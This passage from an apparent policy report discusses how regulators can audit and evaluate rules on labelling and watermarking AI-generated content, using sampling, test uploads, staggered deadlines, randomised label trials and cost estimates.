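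A bigger sample doesn't help if coders disagree about what a deepfake is. The Maastricht coders had moderate to substantial agreement on the main questions before they discussed their differences, and found partly generated and multi-part videos hardest to classify. Regulators could reduce the disagreement by publishing a set of coded examples, especially borderline ones. A larger sample would also miss fakes that are too convincing for coders to recognise.

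Software could reduce the work by first sorting posts into likely and unlikely fakes. The auditor could then check most of the likely fakes and a smaller random sample of the rest. Checking only the likely fakes would overstate coverage, because platforms probably miss the same fakes that the auditor's software misses.

### Test uploads, audits and access to data

Test uploads complement random samples because the tester knows how each file was made. The best set would contain four kinds of file: AI images with their marks intact, AI images without marks, untouched photographs, and photographs with minor AI retouching. The first kind tests whether platforms read marks, and the second tests their own detection software. The two kinds of photograph would fill a gap in earlier audits, which uploaded only AI content.

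Measuring false positives takes more files than most audits have used. If a tester uploads 300 new photographs and the platform labels none of them as AI, the tester can be 95% confident that the true false-positive rate is below about 1%. On a platform that receives 10 million genuine photographs a day, a 1% rate would mean 100,000 wrong labels. False-positive rates can be much higher. Sekwenz cites a study of TikTok's COVID-19 warnings in which 37.3% of the videos examined carried a warning despite containing benign information, while 7.7% were harmful or misleading and had no warning.

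Testers should use many ordinary accounts and keep them secret from the platforms. Rijsbosch and colleagues posted all their test files from one empty account in a short period, which they accept may have affected the results. A platform that knew which accounts belonged to the regulator could check their posts more carefully and so appear to comply better than it usually does.

Outsiders still can't see why a platform missed a particular fake. The DSA gives researchers access to platform data in principle, but the research interfaces leave out AI labels, so the Maastricht team had to collect them from the web pages and apps. Rijsbosch and colleagues recommend that platforms share more detailed signals with auditors. The most useful signal would be whether each file had a readable mark when it was uploaded. An auditor could then tell which missed fakes the platform could have caught by reading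 a standard mark and which needed better detection software. Other useful signals are who applied the label, when, and how many people had already seen the post.

Providers of text generators could supply some of the missing evidence immediately. Nemecek and colleagues want them to publish detector scores, matching answers with and without the watermark, and their settings, including how much of their output is too predictable to carry a watermark. The other three proposals depend on more than one company: officially accredited independent auditors, a common test, and a common way to send text to every provider's detector.

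The EU code partly covers the last of these. According to CEPIC's *European AI Office releases Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, by 2 February 2027 signatories must either use a public industry standard that routes a query to the right detector or put a readable signpost in the content that names that detector. An auditor could then send a mixed set of files through the system and count how many reach the right detector.

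Delbianco and colleagues propose that each provider also publish a certificate for its text watermark before launch. The certificate would list the languages, text lengths and kinds of editing the provider had tested, including those where the detector failed. Each use of the detector would produce a signed report with one of three results: watermark supported, not supported or inconclusive. The provider would set separate limits for wrongly finding a watermark and wrongly ruling one out, because a false accusation usually does more harm than a missed detection. After any important change to the model or detector, the provider would have to test again.

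A watermark detector that reports a result only when the evidence is strong enough will often be inconclusive. In one simulation, after an editor replaced 10% of the tokens, the detector confirmed the watermark in 24% of watermarked texts with 200 tokens and 90% of those with 3,200. A regulator that rewarded providers for fewer inconclusive results would encourage them to guess.

Delbianco and colleagues also identify a bad incentive in the code. Providers may restrict access to a text detector while it is unreliable, so a provider that improves its detector loses a reason to restrict access. Regulators could weaken this incentive by giving independent testers full access from the start, however unreliable the detector is.

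### Finding out what the law caused

Good measures alone can't show that a rule caused a change. Companies had reasons to mark AI content before any law required it, and their tools were improving anyway. Craswell separates ruling out outside causes from isolating the effect of the legal requirement. For example, a new industry standard could raise coverage without the law, and even if a label works, companies might have adopted it voluntarily.

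The simplest precaution is to measure before a deadline and repeat the same test afterwards. The EU has two usable baselines: the 2025 survey that found adequate marking in 38% of 50 image generators, and the Maastricht upload test, run ten weeks before the December deadline for existing generators. Repeating both in early 2027 with the same tools and kinds of file would show how much had changed. But a before-and-after comparison can make a law look responsible for a trend that was already under way, as happened when Los Angeles's restaurant grades were credited with a fall in salmonella that had already begun.

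Staggered deadlines help to separate the law from the trend. New generators had to mark their output from 2 August 2026, and existing ones from 2 December. Suppose marking among existing generators rises from 40% in November to 75% in January, while marking among those launched since August rises from 70% to 80%. The newer generators faced no new deadline in December, so their 10-point rise is an estimate of the general trend. The estimated effect of the December deadline is

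(75 − 40) − (80 − 70) = 25 points.

These figures are invented, and the method has weaknesses. Newer generators may still be catching up with their own August deadline, which would make the estimate too low. Companies may also comply early, as Anthropic did by adding watermarks to older Claude models before December, so a regulator should start measuring several months before the deadline.

Researchers can compare countries when a company changes its product in only some of them. OpenAI planned to watermark eligible ChatGPT text in the EU but not by default elsewhere. Researchers could compare how often platforms find automated accounts posting ChatGPT text in European languages and in other languages, before and after the change. Spanish and Portuguese would make the comparison less clear because most of their speakers live outside Europe.

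California's platform rules take effect on 1 January 2027, which will allow another test. Testers could post the same files from accounts in California and in other states. If the labels differ, the law is the likely cause. Matching labels could mean that the law had no effect or that platforms made the same improvements everywhere. Comparing each platform's results with its own from 2026 would help distinguish these explanations.

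Randomised tests on platforms would give the clearest evidence about label design. A platform could show half its users a label on the picture and the other half a label below it, then compare how often each group shares the post. A regulator shouldn't let platforms withhold a legally required label, but platforms could compare two designs that both comply. To compare a label with no label, they could use harmless posts that the law doesn't require them to label.

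According to *Open Platform Field Experiments*, researchers can assign labels at random to posts or to users. Randomising posts can show whether a label reduces sharing of the post that carries it. To find out whether labels also make people trust unlabelled fakes, researchers have to randomise users, because they need some who see no labels at all.

Platforms also have enough users to detect small effects. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of e standard deviations, each group needs about

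2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / e² people.

The survey effect of a plain "AI-generated" label on belief was 0.14, which would take about 800 people per group to detect. If only about a quarter of users notice the label and the effect shrinks to 0.04, detecting it would take 9,800 per group. Most surveys include fewer people than that, but a large platform could recruit that many in minutes by showing a short question to a random sample of users.

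Regulators can test wording more cheaply before they mandate it. For *How to Disclose?* (2026), a study of crowdfunding, researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite AI disclosures from real Kickstarter projects, changing one feature, such as how explicit or emotional the disclosure was, and keeping the rest as similar as possible. They then randomly assigned participants to read one version. A regulator could test "AI info" against "AI-generated" the same way, as long as it also asked people what they thought the label meant.

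### When to revise or drop a rule

A regulator should decide what would count as failure before it sees the results. Otherwise it can defend a rule by pointing to whichever figure improved. If the rule fails, the right response depends on which step in the disclosure process failed.

| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| Platforms miss files that still carry a readable mark | Enforce against the platforms, or give them a clear duty to read marks |
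| Most unlabelled fakes arrive without a mark | Act on generators that don't add marks, and stop expecting much from metadata |
| Viewers don't notice the labels | Change their position or design |
| Viewers notice them but take "AI-generated" to mean "false" | Change the wording, or require labels on fewer kinds of harmless content |
| False positives cost many creators their audience | Require stronger evidence or human review before a platform restricts a post |
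| Honest users disclose and lose trust, while concealment stays common | Narrow the duty to uses that matter and that someone can check |
| Labels reach viewers but don't improve discernment | Drop deception as a reason for the rule, and keep it only if another goal justifies the cost |

The last row covers rules that serve another goal, such as the right to know, even if they fail to reduce deception. But if a visible label made people worse at telling true from false and few understood it, the case for dropping it would be strong.

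Falling short of its goal isn't enough reason to drop a rule. *Disclosure as Distribution*, a reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, argues that "the absence of total success is not the same thing as failure". Regulators should compare a rule's results with what would happen without it. Qian similarly suggests aiming for a tolerable level of AI disinformation instead of perfect detection. That is realistic, but a regulator that never states the tolerable level can call any result a success.

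Regulators can also easily mistake an imprecise study for evidence that a rule doesn't work. Suppose a regulator decides that a label is worth requiring only if it helps at least 3 in every 100 viewers reject a fake. A study that finds an improvement of 0.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of plus or minus 1 point, rules out a benefit that large. If the margin is 5 points, the true benefit could be above 3, and the regulator needs a more precise study before dropping the rule.

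Before giving up on marking, the European Commission could set binding common rules. Nemecek and colleagues point out that Article 50(7) of the AI Act allows this if the voluntary code proves inadequate. A shared test with numerical limits would be a sensible first use of that power, because without one the Commission would struggle to show that the code had failed.

### What measuring costs

An audit of coverage is cheap by the standards of technology regulation. If two people each spend three minutes on each of 3,100 posts, the coding takes 310 hours and, at an assumed €50 an hour, costs €15,500. The maximum fine for a large company that breaks the AI Act's transparency rules is at least €15 million, about a thousand times as much. The real cost of an audit would be higher, because some posts take much longer and someone has to collect the data, train the coders and settle disagreements,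 but a national regulator could afford even ten times as much.

Testing text watermarks can be expensive for small providers. In Delbianco and colleagues' method, a provider needs at least 99 unmarked texts in each category to limit false positives to 1%. Five languages, four text lengths and three levels of editing make 60 categories, or 5,940 texts. Collecting enough texts is easy in English but may be hard in Maltese. Regulators could supply a common collection of human-written texts, which would also stop providers from choosing texts that suit their own detectors.

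Measurement poses some risks to users. An experiment on a live platform may expose people to fakes without their consent, and detailed viewing records can reveal someone's politics or health. Researchers can usually work with viewing totals for each post instead of each person's viewing history. When they upload test posts, they can choose dull subjects and delete the posts quickly, as the Maastricht team did with its videos of people walking down a street.

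Publishing too much detail could also help people evade the rules. A list of the exact edits that defeat each detector would help fraudsters as well as auditors. Delbianco and colleagues suggest publishing overall results and giving the confidential material to independent assessors. Error rates should be public in any case, because anyone wrongly accused on the basis of a detector's result needs them to challenge it.
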